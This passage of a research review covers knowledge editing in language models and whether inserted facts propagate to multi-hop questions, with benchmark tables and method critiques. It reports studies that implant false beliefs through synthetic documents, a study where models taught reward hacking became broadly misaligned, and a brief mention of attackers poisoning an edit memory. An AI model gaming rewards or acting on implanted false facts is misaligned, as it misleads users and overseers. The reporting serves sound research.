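| LLaMA 3 8B | Narrative | 100 | 52.5 | 65.0 | 38.8 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | Referencing | 100 | 97.5 | 84.0 | 92.5 |
| Gemma 7B | Narrative | 100 | 49.9 | 55.0 | 36.2 |
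| Gemma 7B | Referencing | 95.0 | 92.5 | 68.0 | 81.2 |

On a 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 3, two-hop accuracy rose from 35.0 to 91.2 per cent.

The two-hop questions ask which animal the capital of Andoria is famous for. No training passage connects Andoria with the lion, so to answer correctly the models must have combined two new facts, which Balesni and colleagues' models could not do at all. This test was easier, with only 20 chains of a single kind and five worked examples in the prompt, but guessing among 20 animals would still be right only 5 per cent of the time. The other columns are weaker evidence because guessing gets half of the comparisons right, and because both texts sometimes name the city before the country, which gave the models some practice with the reversed order.

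Zhang and colleagues conclude that models learn which words occur together from Narrative text, but learn the fact itself from Referencing text. Models trained on Narrative text gave "Copperton" a high probability after both "The capital city of Andoria is" and "The capital city of Andoria is not", while those trained on Referencing text distinguished between the two prompts.

Referencing text doesn't remove co-occurrence. Copperton appears in every passage about Andoria's capital, while each of the other 19 cities appears in only about one in six. The difference in which word the model has to predict is probably more important. In a narrative sentence, that word is often "Copperton". In the colour passage it is "green", which the model can predict only by working out the capital without stating it and finding its colour earlier in the passage. Training then favours a representation of Copperton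 that a further step can use, as Shi's account requires.

The researchers reset the trained layers to their original weights, one after another, to find out where the facts were stored. After Narrative training, direct answers depended mainly on changes in the middle layers, while multiple-choice answers depended on the lowest third. After Referencing training, both depended on the lowest third. But storing a fact in the lower layers is not enough to make it usable. When the researchers trained only the lowest third of LLaMA 3 8B on Narrative text, two-hop accuracy hardly changed, at 40.5 per cent.

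A method they call active forgetting worked better. They trained the whole model on Narrative text, reset the upper two thirds of the layers, and trained it on the same text again. Two-hop accuracy rose from 38.8 to 51.2 per cent on the 8B model and from 35.0 to 46.2 per cent on the 70B model. The reset raises the loss, so the lower layers keep learning. The improvement supports Dai and colleagues' view that training stops too early because the model can already recite the facts. Referencing text still helped far more than active forgetting.

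On MQuAKE's real changes, Referencing text raised the 8B model's multi-hop accuracy to 74.6 per cent, compared with 61.3 per cent for plain statements. But most of these facts were not new to the model, which could already answer 81 per cent of the single-hop questions before training.

### Practice questions for each edit

CaKE, a method by Yao and colleagues, adds similar exercises to ordinary fine-tuning. They based it on their study of how unedited models answer two-hop questions. These models usually answer correctly only if the bridge entity reaches the last token of the question in an early enough layer. In Llama-3-8B, they could decode the bridge entity at that token in 68 per cent of the questions the model answered correctly, on average at layer 13. When the model never managed to apply the second relation to the bridge entity, they could decode it in only 18 per cent of questions,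 on average at layer 21. Copying the hidden state from the end of the bridge's description to the last token repaired many of these failures.

CaKE therefore gives the model practice in using a new fact at different points in the forward pass. For Lena Hart, the training data would contain three kinds of text:

- plain statements that she is a citizen of Japan;
- questions in which the new fact comes last, such as one that describes three people's clothes and asks for the citizenship of the person in green;
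- questions in which it comes first, such as one about a book that covers Japan on page 6 and China on page 72, and asks on which page Lena Hart's country appears.

CaKE uses a language model to write questions from templates, then trains the edited model with LoRA to answer them. On a version of MQuAKE with chains of two to four hops, Llama-3-8B reached 57.1 per cent accuracy with CaKE, 36.5 with IFMET and 24.6 with LoRA on the plain facts. Qwen2.5-7B reached 63.1 per cent with CaKE and 25.9 with LoRA.

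Part of this lead comes from a weak baseline. The LoRA-trained Qwen model answered only 36.5 per cent of the single-hop questions correctly, compared with 90.3 per cent for CaKE, so it had often failed to learn the fact itself. On Llama-3-70B, where both methods scored above 90 per cent on single-hop questions, CaKE led by 13 points on multi-hop questions.

### Background stories and a better-informed teacher

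In *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*, Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026) have the model produce most of its own training data. In their example, an invented man, Robert Sterling, becomes chief executive of McDonald's.

1. Another language model, Gemini 3, writes a short background story explaining the change.
2. The unedited model lists facts it already knows about McDonald's, such as its slogan, and writes questions that combine them with the new fact. One asks for the slogan of the company that Sterling leads.
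3. A teacher, which is the same unedited model with the story in its prompt, answers the questions.
4. A student copy learns to give the same answers, usually without seeing the story.

The last step minimises

D_KL(p_θ(r | c, q) ‖ p_θ′(r | q)),

where c is the story, q the question, r the teacher's answer, θ the original weights and θ′ the student's. The divergence D_KL is zero when both assign the same probabilities to every possible answer. The student therefore learns from the teacher's full set of probabilities as well as from the words it chose.

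The table shows Qwen3-32B's multi-hop accuracy on MQuAKE, in per cent. Each method inserted all the edits together. Without chain of thought, the models in the first three rows each recalled at least 98 per cent of the edited facts.

| Training | Without chain of thought | With chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on direct questions | 23.7 | 27.1 |
| Teacher's answers to direct questions | 36.0 | 41.8 |
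| Teacher's answers to multi-hop questions | 89.0 | 43.6 |
| The same, with the teacher's written reasoning | – | 83.0 |

The second and third rows use the same stories and the same loss, so the jump from 36.0 to 89.0 per cent must come from the multi-hop questions. It is less clear that the model learned to derive new consequences from them. If Lena Hart becomes Japanese, her country's capital and head of state are obvious topics for practice questions, and the benchmark may ask about them too. Gao and colleagues also tested the models on reworded questions, but these needed the same facts to answer. The scores are also higher than in most studies because the researchers kept only cases that the unedited model could answer from its original knowledge.

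Chain of thought, which usually helps, halved the accuracy of the model trained only on final answers. Many MQuAKE edits are implausible, and when the model wrote out its reasoning, it sometimes called the new fact fictional and went back to the old one. Training on the teacher's reasoning as well as the final answers largely prevented this.

Replacing the stories with bare statements substantially reduced both recall and multi-hop accuracy. Without the stories, some teacher models generated text about having to accept the user's fact even though it conflicted with their prior knowledge, and the student model learned to treat the fact as a temporary assumption.

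The edits in a second benchmark, FictBio, are plausible and mostly introduce invented people. Fine-tuning on direct questions already reached 86.5 per cent accuracy, and the full method reached 93.8 per cent. The model knows nothing else about an invented person, so the answer to many of these questions is probably the inserted name. When questions needed two or three new facts, the full method answered 71.9 per cent correctly without chain of thought and 99.0 per cent with it.

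### Which questions improve?

Shi tested CaKE and a version of the self-distillation method separately on questions whose answer is not the inserted object. Shi also tested BRACE (Tang et al., 2026), which is designed to give the bridge entity the same representation in both facts of a chain. Whenever the training text mentions the bridge entity, BRACE adds a description from a shared list, as in "the Japanese automotive manufacturer Toyota".

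In the table, "All" is the standard two-hop test and "First" contains only the 213 first-hop edits. Scores are percentages.

| Training text | Qwen2.5-7B, All | Qwen2.5-7B, First | Llama-3-8B, All | Llama-3-8B, First | Qwen3-8B, All | Qwen3-8B, First |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement and paraphrases | 71 | 30 | 68 | 30 | 67 | 30 |
| CaKE | 75 | 27 | 75 | 34 | 73 | 31 |
| Self-distillation | 70 | 34 | 73 | 38 | 75 | 38 |
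| BRACE | 59 | 36 | 70 | 37 | 67 | 36 |

For Qwen2.5, the answer to 241 of the 300 standard questions is the inserted object itself, which the training text already contains. CaKE beats plain fine-tuning by 4 to 7 points on the standard test but shows no clear gain on first-hop edits. Qwen2.5's results on RippleEdits are similar. On second-hop edits, CaKE scored 96 per cent and plain fine-tuning scored 76, although there were only 25 such questions. On first-hop edits, CaKE scored 31 per cent and plain fine-tuning scored 30. CaKE therefore seems to help the model give the inserted object, such as "Japan", as an answer in more situations, but not to help it use that object to retrieve another fact.

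This is surprising because CaKE's questions about page numbers give the model practice using the new fact as a first step. One possible reason is that the model sees the same few questions 40 times, so it can memorise that the answer is page 6. Zhang and colleagues taught 40 facts together and varied the colours and cities at random, which makes memorising less useful. Nobody seems to have tested whether this explains the difference.

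In Shi's experiments, self-distillation gained 4 to 8 points on first-hop edits, with overlapping confidence intervals. Gao and colleagues report a much larger improvement, but Shi used models at most a quarter of the size, inserted each edit separately, wrote about five questions per edit and gave the teacher the new fact instead of a story. Shi's result therefore doesn't refute theirs, but it shows that a few multi-hop questions are not enough to make an inserted fact usable.

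BRACE also gained only 6 or 7 points, even though Shi allowed it longer answers to make room for the description it tends to put before every name. BRACE was designed for chains in which both facts are new, whereas Shi's test questions combine a new fact with an old one.

### Writing the consequences into the data

A more direct remedy is to work out the consequences in advance and train on them too. Lampinen and colleagues, whose fine-tuned models had failed on reversed descriptions of celebrities, put the training documents in a model's prompt and asked it to write rephrasings, reversals and other inferences. Adding these to the fine-tuning data made the models generalise better. For the reversals, however, the gain is not propagation, because the prompted model had already inferred the reversed sentences and the training data now contained them.

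In *New News*, Park and colleagues had models write questions and answers about each news item, then trained the models on these without showing the item. This taught the news better than plain fine-tuning did. Placing the news item before the questions during training made learning worse, probably because the model could find the answers in the prompt, so training did little to store them. That would also explain why Gao and colleagues usually don't show the story to the student.

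In *From Style to Facts*, Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025) fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 models on many kinds of data. The models learned facts better from questions and answers than from articles, but still struggled to use the new facts in multi-step reasoning, even after training on similar examples.

Writing a fact's consequences into the training text works best when someone can predict what users will ask. A change of citizenship affects a person's passport, voting rights, head of state and much else, and each of those changes has further consequences.

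### Thousands of documents about one false fact

Synthetic document fine-tuning uses varied text on a much larger scale. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used it to teach Llama 3.3 70B false claims, such as that cakes should bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. For each claim, they wrote a description of a world in which it is true, with background, supporting reasons and possible implications. A language model turned this description into 40,000 news articles, textbook passages, academic papers and other documents, totaling about 20 million tokens. They mixed these with the same number of ordinary web documents and trained the model with LoRA, usually on one claim at a time.

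They looked for effects of 24 false claims in three kinds of task. For the cake claim, the model might write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a bakery kitchen or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Another language model judged whether each response fitted the false claim or the true fact. The trained models used most of the claims in all three kinds of task, while models edited with AlphaEdit mostly did not. A persuasive prompt also worked well at first, but the prompted models often gave up the claim when questioned. The trained models usually defended it, except when it contradicted basic knowledge. One model used an inverse-cube law of gravity to solve physics problems, yet recognised the law as false when asked to find the errors in a text.

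Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents fixed at 40,000 and varied the number of distinct prompts used to generate them. At one extreme, all the documents were paraphrases of the original description. More variety hardly affected the model's answers to direct questions but greatly improved its use of the claim in related tasks. This is good evidence that more varied training text can make a fact much easier to use without making it easier to recall.

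However, the experiment can't fully separate propagation from recall. The original description contains implications of the inserted fact, and a more varied collection of texts probably states more of them. For example, an invented bakery manual might state the same safety rules that the test covers. Some effects are harder to explain as recall, such as the false law of gravity changing a model's estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

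These tasks also differ from two-hop questions because the model can write out its reasoning. The tests show that the model retrieves the claim when it is relevant and relies on it, but not that it can combine the claim with another fact without writing out the steps.

Without precautions, the trained models also mentioned the claim in answers to distantly related questions, which could raise their test scores. Adding web text to the training data and starting each synthetic document with a special marker, which the model did not have to predict, greatly reduced these mentions but had little effect on how firmly the models held the claim. So excessive mentions don't explain all of the success.

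The method also needs far more text than the others. For most claims, the effect appeared only after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. Shi's comparison between inserted facts and the models' own facts used one sentence and six paraphrases, so it doesn't show what fine-tuning could achieve with this much text.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, offer indirect evidence that training documents need not spell out a fact's consequences. They trained one Qwen3-8B model on documents about up to 10,000 false facts, each document preceded by the fact it assumes. They then gave the model new facts in its prompt. On questions about causes and on rough estimates, it used most kinds of these facts nearly as often as models trained on 10,000 documents about the same fact. Since it had read no documents about the new facts, it must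 have worked out their consequences itself. But the facts were in its prompt, which makes them easier to use than facts stored in its weights.

They also found that training on one fact at a time made the models much worse at telling real people, places and things from invented ones, while the model trained on thousands of facts kept most of this ability. All the models scored about as well as the original on three general capability tests, so such tests can miss this kind of damage.

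Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tested whether such training also affects what a model learns later. Models that learn reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, can become misaligned in unrelated situations. To try to prevent this, the researchers trained models on documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable. The models then described reward hacking favourably, but still became broadly misaligned after learning to do it. Telling the models during the later training that reward hacking was acceptable did prevent the misalignment. Jose and Stastny conclude that synthetic documents can predictably steer later learning when they add a new association, but have unpredictable effects when they must override an existing one.

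## Does it help to learn the update rule, or to keep facts outside the weights?

Even with richer training text, the update rule is still gradient descent, which changes the weights in whatever way makes the text more probable. Some researchers have changed the rule instead, so that updating the weights on one plain sentence also makes the model get the consequences right. Others leave the weights alone and store new facts as text for the model to read when needed.

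### Training a network to transform the gradient

The designers of MEND trained its second network, called a hypernetwork, so that the edited model would answer paraphrases of the new fact. Liu, Durrett and Choi (2025), in *PropMEND*, train it on questions about the fact's consequences. For Lena Hart, one training step would go like this:

1. The model, with weights W, reads the sentence f, "Lena Hart is a citizen of Japan". The usual loss on it is L_inner = −log p_W(f).
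2. The hypernetwork g, which has its own weights φ, transforms the gradient of this loss. The result updates the model: W̃ = W + g_φ(∇L_inner).
3. The updated model answers P questions about consequences, such as who heads the state of Hart's country. With qᵢ for a question, aᵢ for its right answer and x for an unrelated question, the outer loss is
L_outer = −(c/P)·Σ log p_W̃(aᵢ | qᵢ) + D_KL(p_W(· | x) ‖ p_W̃(· | x)).
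4. Gradient descent changes φ to lower the outer loss. The model goes back to W for the next fact.

The last term of the outer loss penalises changes in how the model answers the unrelated question. The coefficient c, typically 0.1, sets the balance between the terms. After training, inserting a new fact takes only the first two steps and requires no questions.

The table shows results for Llama-3.2-1B on RippleEdits, in per cent. Liu and colleagues separate consequences whose answer appears in the inserted sentence from those whose answer does not, because a model can get the first kind right by repeating the sentence. The last column covers cases where the answer should stay the same and does not appear in the sentence.

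| Method | Consequences, answer in the sentence | Consequences, answer not in the sentence | Facts that should not change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 11.6 | 9.2 | 27.7 |
| Full fine-tuning | 76.0 | 7.8 | 16.0 |
| MEMIT | 17.0 | 12.7 | 24.5 |
| MEND | 64.5 | 8.2 | 23.6 |
| PropMEND | 75.7 | 22.4 | 35.4 |
| Fact in the prompt | 36.7 | 22.4 | 28.7 |

On the consequences that can't be copied, PropMEND does as well as putting the fact in the prompt. But it also beats the unedited model by almost 8 points on questions the edit doesn't affect (last column), where an edit should bring no improvement. The hypernetwork may have learned from its 3,686 training edits what answers such questions tend to have, which could also explain part of its 13-point gain on consequences.

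RippleEdits also includes questions about obscure entities that a small model has learned little about. Liu and colleagues therefore built Controlled RippleEdit around 189 well-known entities and 38 relations. In one example, an invented person, Adam Jacobson, was born in the United States, lived in South Korea and retired to China. One question is what currency is used in the country where he was born. The researchers trained the hypernetwork on 4,000 such stories, then tested Qwen2.5-1.5B on new stories, some with real entities or relations that had not appeared in the hypernetwork's training.

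| Real entities and relations in the test | No edit (%) | Best other weight change (%) | PropMEND (%) | Larger PropMEND (%) | Fact in the prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both seen in training | 8.0 | 16.0 | 64.0 | 98.5 | 63.1 |
| New entities | 6.8 | 16.1 | 34.7 | 42.2 | 59.4 |
| New relations | 10.5 | 13.9 | 33.3 | 42.9 | 58.6 |
| Both new | 9.1 | 11.2 | 17.7 | 17.8 | 51.9 |

PropMEND's gain over the unedited model is 56 points when the entities and relations are familiar, but it falls to 28 with new entities, 23 with new relations and 9 when both are new. A larger version, with 3.4 billion parameters instead of 163 million and trained on 30,000 stories, is almost perfect on familiar entities and relations but no better when both are new.

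If the hypernetwork had learned a general way to encode a country so that later layers can use it, the results should depend much less on the choice of country and question. It may instead have learned many specific links, such as the one between the United States and the dollar, and written them into the model along with the new fact.

Even so, PropMEND shows that a weight change computed from one plain sentence can make a fact usable. When Liu and colleagues trained a version of the same hypernetwork on paraphrases instead of consequences, its accuracy on familiar material was 10.6 per cent, compared with 56.7 per cent for the original. The stories, the model and the edited layers were the same, so the difference came from the training objective. This counts against the idea that weights can't hold a new fact in usable form.

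### Optimising a fact together with its neighbours

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, insert the consequences explicitly. Their method, JNO, first uses logical rules and prompts to build one list of facts that should change with the edit, together with their new answers, and another of facts that should stay the same. For Lena Hart, the first list might include that Naruhito is her head of state, and the second might include her birth year.

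Like ROME, JNO assigns each fact a key k and searches for a value v. It finds the values for the edit and all its listed consequences together, by minimising

L = Σᵢ −log P(oᵢ | vᵢ) + α·Σᵢ (1 + dᵢ)‖vᵢ − Wkᵢ‖² + β·Σᵢ﹤ⱼ sᵢⱼ‖vᵢ − vⱼ‖².

The first sum rewards values that produce the right new objects oᵢ. The second keeps each value close to the layer's current output, Wkᵢ. The number dᵢ measures how closely the key resembles the key of any fact that should stay the same, so the penalty is larger where a change is more likely to affect such a fact.

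The last sum pulls together the values of facts with similar keys, because mapping similar keys to distant values makes the matrix more sensitive to other inputs too. If two keys are 0.1 apart and their values are 2 apart, the matrix must stretch the difference between the keys twentyfold. The weight sᵢⱼ is roughly 1/‖kᵢ − kⱼ‖², so it is large when two keys are close.

JNO then checks whether the new values would produce the right answers. It rejects the edit if the answer is wrong for the main fact or for more than one of the consequences. On Llama-3-8B it rejected 3.7 per cent of edits, and the results below include them. For the rest, an update like AlphaEdit's writes the values into the weights. The table shows scores, in per cent, on 839 edits from RippleEdits.

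| Method | Edit recalled | Logical generalisation | Compositionality I and II | Subject aliasing | Relation specificity | Preservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 95.2 | 58.3 | 38.9 | 61.1 | 43.5 | 37.6 |
| AlphaEdit | 99.2 | 60.5 | 43.2 | 62.6 | 55.7 | 41.4 |
| JNO | 96.2 | 72.1 | 58.2 | 73.3 | 72.4 | 63.8 |

All three methods inserted the listed consequences along with the edit. MEMIT scores 58.3 per cent on logical generalisation here, but scored only 18.6 per cent in Dong and colleagues' test on the same model. The two studies differ in other ways too, but inserting the consequences directly probably accounts for much of the improvement.

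JNO's joint objective adds 12 points over AlphaEdit on logical generalisation and 15 on compositionality, and it preserves other facts better. Removing the last sum from the objective lowered each of the three propagation scores by about 11 points. Removing the second sum lowered relation specificity by 16 points and preservation by 19. These results fit the key-value account, in which related facts interfere with each other if an editor sets their values separately.

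JNO must be given the consequences and their correct answers before it makes the edit. In an audit of 200 edits from each of three data sets, 89.7 per cent of the neighbourhoods had no invalid or conflicting facts among those inspected. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a finite list can't guarantee correct answers about consequences that aren't on it, and they suggest holding out some consequences as a stronger test. Without such a test, high scores could largely reflect recall of the inserted consequences.

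### Keeping the fact in text

MeLLo, which Zhong and colleagues introduced alongside MQuAKE, stores each edit as a sentence and leaves the model unchanged. To find the head of state of Lena Hart's country, it works through the question in a loop:

1. The model writes a subquestion: "Which country is Lena Hart a citizen of?"
2. It gives a tentative answer from its weights: Italy.
3. A separate retrieval model finds the stored sentence most similar to the subquestion: "Lena Hart is a citizen of Japan."
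4. The model checks whether this sentence contradicts its answer. It does, so the answer becomes Japan.
5. The model asks who heads the Japanese state and answers "Naruhito". The closest stored sentence doesn't contradict this, so the answer stands.

When edited facts are kept in memory outside the weights, the model never has to combine two facts internally, just as with chain of thought. With only one chain's edits in memory, GPT-J answered 38.9 per cent of MQuAKE questions correctly, compared with 11.8 per cent after MEMIT and 39.5 per cent before any edit. The unedited model evidently reasoned about as well with the new facts as with its own, but this doesn't show what an edited model's weights contain.

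With the edits for 3,000 chains in memory, GPT-J's accuracy fell to 14.2 per cent and GPT-3.5's fell from 52.1 to 30.9 per cent, because the retrieval model had to find the right sentence among thousands. On the real changes, GPT-3.5 still scored 85.5 per cent with everything stored, but those changes involve only 96 distinct edits, according to *PokeMQA* (Gu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023).

A system can reach the right final answer through wrong steps, so Gu and colleagues also counted how often it got every intermediate answer right. When they tested the real changes one at a time, LLaMA-2-7B with MeLLo gave the right final answer in 97.7 per cent of cases but got all the steps right in only 0.2 per cent.

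PokeMQA uses two small trained classifiers instead of asking the language model to spot contradictions. One discards most stored edits, and the other compares the remaining ones with the subquestion. When all the edits for 3,000 MQuAKE chains were stored, GPT-3.5 got every step right in 39.8 per cent of cases with PokeMQA and 25.3 per cent with MeLLo.

The same study tested whether writing out the steps also helps a model use facts inserted into its weights. LLaMA-2-7B had to break MQuAKE questions into steps, with only the edits for one chain of facts inserted. It got every step right in 5.4 per cent of cases after ROME, 6.4 per cent after MEMIT and 7.3 per cent after fine-tuning. A stripped-down PokeMQA, which kept the facts in text, reached 29.3 per cent.

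Each step requires only one fact, so a badly formed bridge state can't easily explain this difference. The edited models may have failed to recall the new fact in a longer prompt, or the edits may have damaged their ability to follow the required format.

*RippleCoT* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2024) adds five worked examples to the prompt, each with a new fact, a question, written reasoning and an answer. With these examples, GPT-J reached 81.7 per cent on MQuAKE, about twice the unedited model's score on its original facts. The examples come from MQuAKE itself by default. When GPT-J wrote them without any examples to copy, its accuracy was 69.5 per cent. GPT-4o scored 87.9 per cent with RippleCoT and 79.1 per cent when prompted only to think step by step, so stronger models benefit less from the examples.

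These high scores may partly reflect copying. In 1,852 of 3,000 test cases, one of the edits already contains the final answer (Wu, Ding and colleagues, 2025, *Robust Knowledge Editing via Explicit Reasoning Chains for Distractor-Resilient Multi-Hop QA*).

### Models that reason before answering

Wu and colleagues tested the older loops on the much stronger DeepSeek-V3. For their own method, Reason-KE, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, in which the model restates the new facts, decides which are relevant and works out the answer in one response.

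| Method and model | 2 hops (%) | 3 hops (%) | 4 hops (%) | 4 hops with irrelevant facts added (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeLLo, DeepSeek-V3 | 80.9 | 40.3 | 9.3 | 11.0 |
| PokeMQA, DeepSeek-V3 | 84.1 | 61.4 | 16.0 | 9.1 |
| Reason-KE, Qwen2.5-7B | 97.0 | 88.9 | 95.6 | 81.1 |

The older loops therefore still did poorly on long chains with a stronger model, since a mistake at any step can spoil the answer. Reasoning mainly helped Qwen choose the right facts. Trained to give only the answer, it scored 92.0 per cent with just the relevant facts in the prompt, but 38.4 per cent with the largest number of irrelevant facts added. With reasoning, it scored 93.8 and 87.5 per cent.

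Wu and colleagues built their training data from MQuAKE's full set of 9,218 invented cases, from which Zhong and colleagues drew the 3,000 test cases. They report that their training and test questions don't overlap, but unless they removed the test cases first, the scores are too high. The test is also much easier with a few irrelevant facts than with a memory of thousands. *Reason-KE++* (2025) reports 95.5 per cent after adding reinforcement learning that rewards the reasoning steps as well as the answer.

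*Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares weight editing with text retrieval on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model trained to reason. The retrieval method, SCR, puts relevant stored text into the prompt. The consequences tested include aliases and reversed relations.

| Method | One edit: recalled (%) | One edit: consequences (%) | Many edits in sequence: recalled (%) | Many edits in sequence: consequences (%) |
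|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 3.0 | 4.4 | 3.0 | 4.4 |
| ROME | 36.0 | 18.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 43.0 | 8.9 | 46.0 | 7.6 |
| SCR | 85.0 | 41.9 | 90.0 | 45.3 |

The model does far better with SCR than with the weight editors, but it still gets more than half of the consequences wrong. After weight edits, the model often gave the new answer as its next word, then returned to the old fact while reasoning and sometimes invented an explanation. If the old fact remains in the weights, longer reasoning gives the model more chances to return to it.

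Putting a fact in the prompt can cause a similar conflict. *Decoupling Reasoning and Knowledge Injection for In-Context Knowledge Editing* (2025) found that new facts that contradict a model's existing knowledge can disrupt its chain of thought, and proposed keeping the reasoning separate from the edits. None of these studies tested the strongest reasoning models of 2026, which may handle such conflicts better.

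### Costs of each approach

PropMEND does most of its computation before the first edit. After the hypernetwork is trained, inserting 50 facts and answering the questions took 102 seconds longer than running the unedited model, compared with 1,059 seconds longer for MEMIT and 1,442 for full fine-tuning. But the hypernetwork can be as large as the model it edits. Liu and colleagues tested only one edit at a time, and in a preliminary study PropMEND tended to make long answers worse.

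Storing a sentence takes almost no time, but retrieval and longer prompts slow down the answer to every later question. Ren and colleagues found no method that was fast at both editing and answering. Iterative methods such as MeLLo are particularly slow because they call the model repeatedly, whereas Reason-KE needs one response.

Storing facts as text avoids damaging the weights. In the test on the reasoning model, SCR left the score on unrelated questions unchanged, while a sequence of AlphaEdit edits roughly halved it. After 100 ROME edits, the model could solve almost no mathematics problems, but AlphaEdit largely preserved that ability.

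Stored text can cause its own errors. When Zhao and colleagues changed the same fact twice, MeLLo's accuracy on GPT-J fell from 41.2 to 8.9 per cent because both versions were in memory, so outdated entries need deleting. *Avoiding Knowledge Edit Skipping in Multi-hop Question Answering with Guided Decomposition* (2025) stores each edit with the simple question it answers, so that the system is less likely to overlook a relevant edit. Gu and colleagues warn that an attacker who can write to the memory can insert false facts.

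The approaches also differ in how much someone must anticipate. JNO needs the consequences of each edit, and PropMEND needs training examples that resemble the questions people will later ask. A text memory needs neither, but the system must find the relevant stored fact. "Which country is Lena Hart a citizen of?" closely matches the stored sentence. "Can Lena Hart vote in Italy's next election?" also depends on her citizenship but doesn't mention it, so a similarity search could return a different fact about her.

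## Do the tests ask for the right consequences?

People can be citizens of two countries, so the sentence "Lena Hart is a citizen of Japan" doesn't settle whether she can vote in Italy's next election. If a model still treats her as an Italian voter, that counts as a failure only if it is clear which answers should change.

### When a new fact leaves the rest open

In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024), Hase, Hofweber and colleagues argue that it is often unclear which consequences an edit should have. They treat editing as belief revision, the philosophical problem of how a rational agent should change its beliefs when it learns something new, and list twelve open problems.

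One problem is that a new fact may fit many possible worlds. If a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, both men could be American, both Canadian or both something else. The philosopher David Lewis proposed choosing the world most similar to the actual one, but often nobody can say which world that is.

Another problem is that editing data sets contain requests such as "The Space Needle is in London" with no source, evidence or surrounding conversation. The example could mean that someone moved the tower from Seattle, that its builders chose London in the first place, or that London has a second tower of the same name. Each reading gives different answers about who commissioned the tower and what stands in Seattle today.

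Other consequences are only probable. If zoologists learn that a new species is a vertebrate, they should revise their estimate of how likely it is to be venomous, but experts may reasonably disagree about how much.

### An edited model and an exact reasoner

Hase and colleagues built an artificial world to study probable consequences with known right answers. They generated 204 million tokens of simple sentences about entities from Wikidata, using five pairs of properties. In each pair, the value of one property makes certain values of the other more likely. For example, where people studied affects their likely occupation. A transformer with 83 million parameters, trained on these sentences, memorised more than 90 per cent of the 100,000 facts in them.

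They compared this model with a Bayesian reasoner that works by counting. If the corpus links subject s and relation r to object o in n_o sentences, the reasoner's probability for that object is

p(o | s, r) = (1 + n_o) / Σⱼ(1 + nⱼ),

where j runs over all possible objects. For an occupation d, it averages over the places u where the person may have studied:

p(d | s) = Σᵤ p(d | u) · p(u | s).

The reasoner treats an edit as many new observations, for instance 1,000. One edit changes where Grace Stone Coates studied to San Salvador University. If the reasoner is now 95 per cent sure of this, and 60 per cent of people from that university are politicians, compared with 10 per cent from her old one, the probability that she is a politician is 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.575. In the actual test, her most likely occupation changed from Hollywood producer to politician for the reasoner, but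 not for the edited model.

The table shows how often the model's answers agreed with the reasoner's, before and after an edit with a rank-1 LoRA.

| Edits | Fact tested | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Edited fact | 96 | 100 |
| All | Dependent fact about the same subject | 93 | 76 |
| Those that should change the dependent fact | Edited fact | 90 | 100 |
| Those that should change the dependent fact | Dependent fact | 97 | 1 |

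The last row shows that almost nothing propagated. It is weaker evidence that the model was irrational, because the reasoner knew in advance which properties depend on which, while the model had to work this out from the text. The model had also read sentences that stated Coates's occupation directly, so a reasoner that didn't know the rules of this world could sensibly have kept the old occupation. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that other Bayesian models are possible and that a larger language model might do better.

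### Consequences that the tester can fix

Much of this difficulty disappears if the tester holds all other facts constant. MQuAKE does this by writing out the whole chain after each edit. If an edit replaces Italy with Japan and Naruhito remains Japan's head of state, the two-hop question has one right answer, and the tester doesn't have to judge which possible world is nearest. Hase and colleagues likewise describe the consequences in MQuAKE and RippleEdits as certain and those in their own work as probable.

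However, an edit doesn't give the model this rule. After the edit that makes Brian O'Nolan, a twentieth-century novelist, the author of *The Comedy of Errors*, a model could infer that an Elizabethan playwright had the same name, rather than that the play's author studied in Dublin. The facts held constant also need a date. Shi lists "Elizabeth II" as a correct answer for the head of state of the country where a band originated, after an edit moved the band's origin to England. She died in 2022, so a model with more recent knowledge might name her successor and be marked wrong.

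Ambiguity alone can't explain why models do better with facts in the prompt than with facts in the weights, since prompted models often answer the same questions in the intended sense. But prompts that begin with "Imagine that" also mark the fact as hypothetical, which is part of the context that Hase and colleagues find edits lack.

### Conflicting edits and incomplete questions

Labels can be wrong even when the rule behind them is clear. In *MQUAKE-REMASTERED*, Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2025), a separate team from MQuAKE's creators, audited MQuAKE's original 3,000 test cases. They found that when researchers insert the edits for many cases together, an edit meant for one case can change the right answer to another.

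Some test cases have the wrong listed answer when their edits are combined with those of other cases. One case changes the official language of Helsinki to Black Speech, which J. R. R. Tolkien invented. Another changes the creator of Finnish to William Shakespeare, and its question is who created the official language of the city where the company Housemarque has its headquarters, which is also Helsinki. The listed answer is Shakespeare, but with both edits in place it should be Tolkien, so a model that propagates both edits correctly gets no credit. The auditors found no such conflicts when they inserted the edits for one case at a time, but 14 cases were affected when they inserted the edits for 100 cases together, and 998 when they inserted all 3,000.

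In 672 cases, all three versions of the question leave out part of the chain. For example, one chain leads from Albert Mohler to his employer to the employer's religion, but the questions ask only for Mohler's own religion.

The corrected version from MQuAKE's creators removes the conflicts between edited cases, but the auditors counted 633 incomplete questions and 17 duplicates in it. They used a language model to rewrite the incomplete questions. For methods that store facts as text, they also hide conflicting edits while the system answers each question. Hiding edits doesn't work for facts stored in the weights, so the auditors provide a separate set of 6,334 cases without conflicts.

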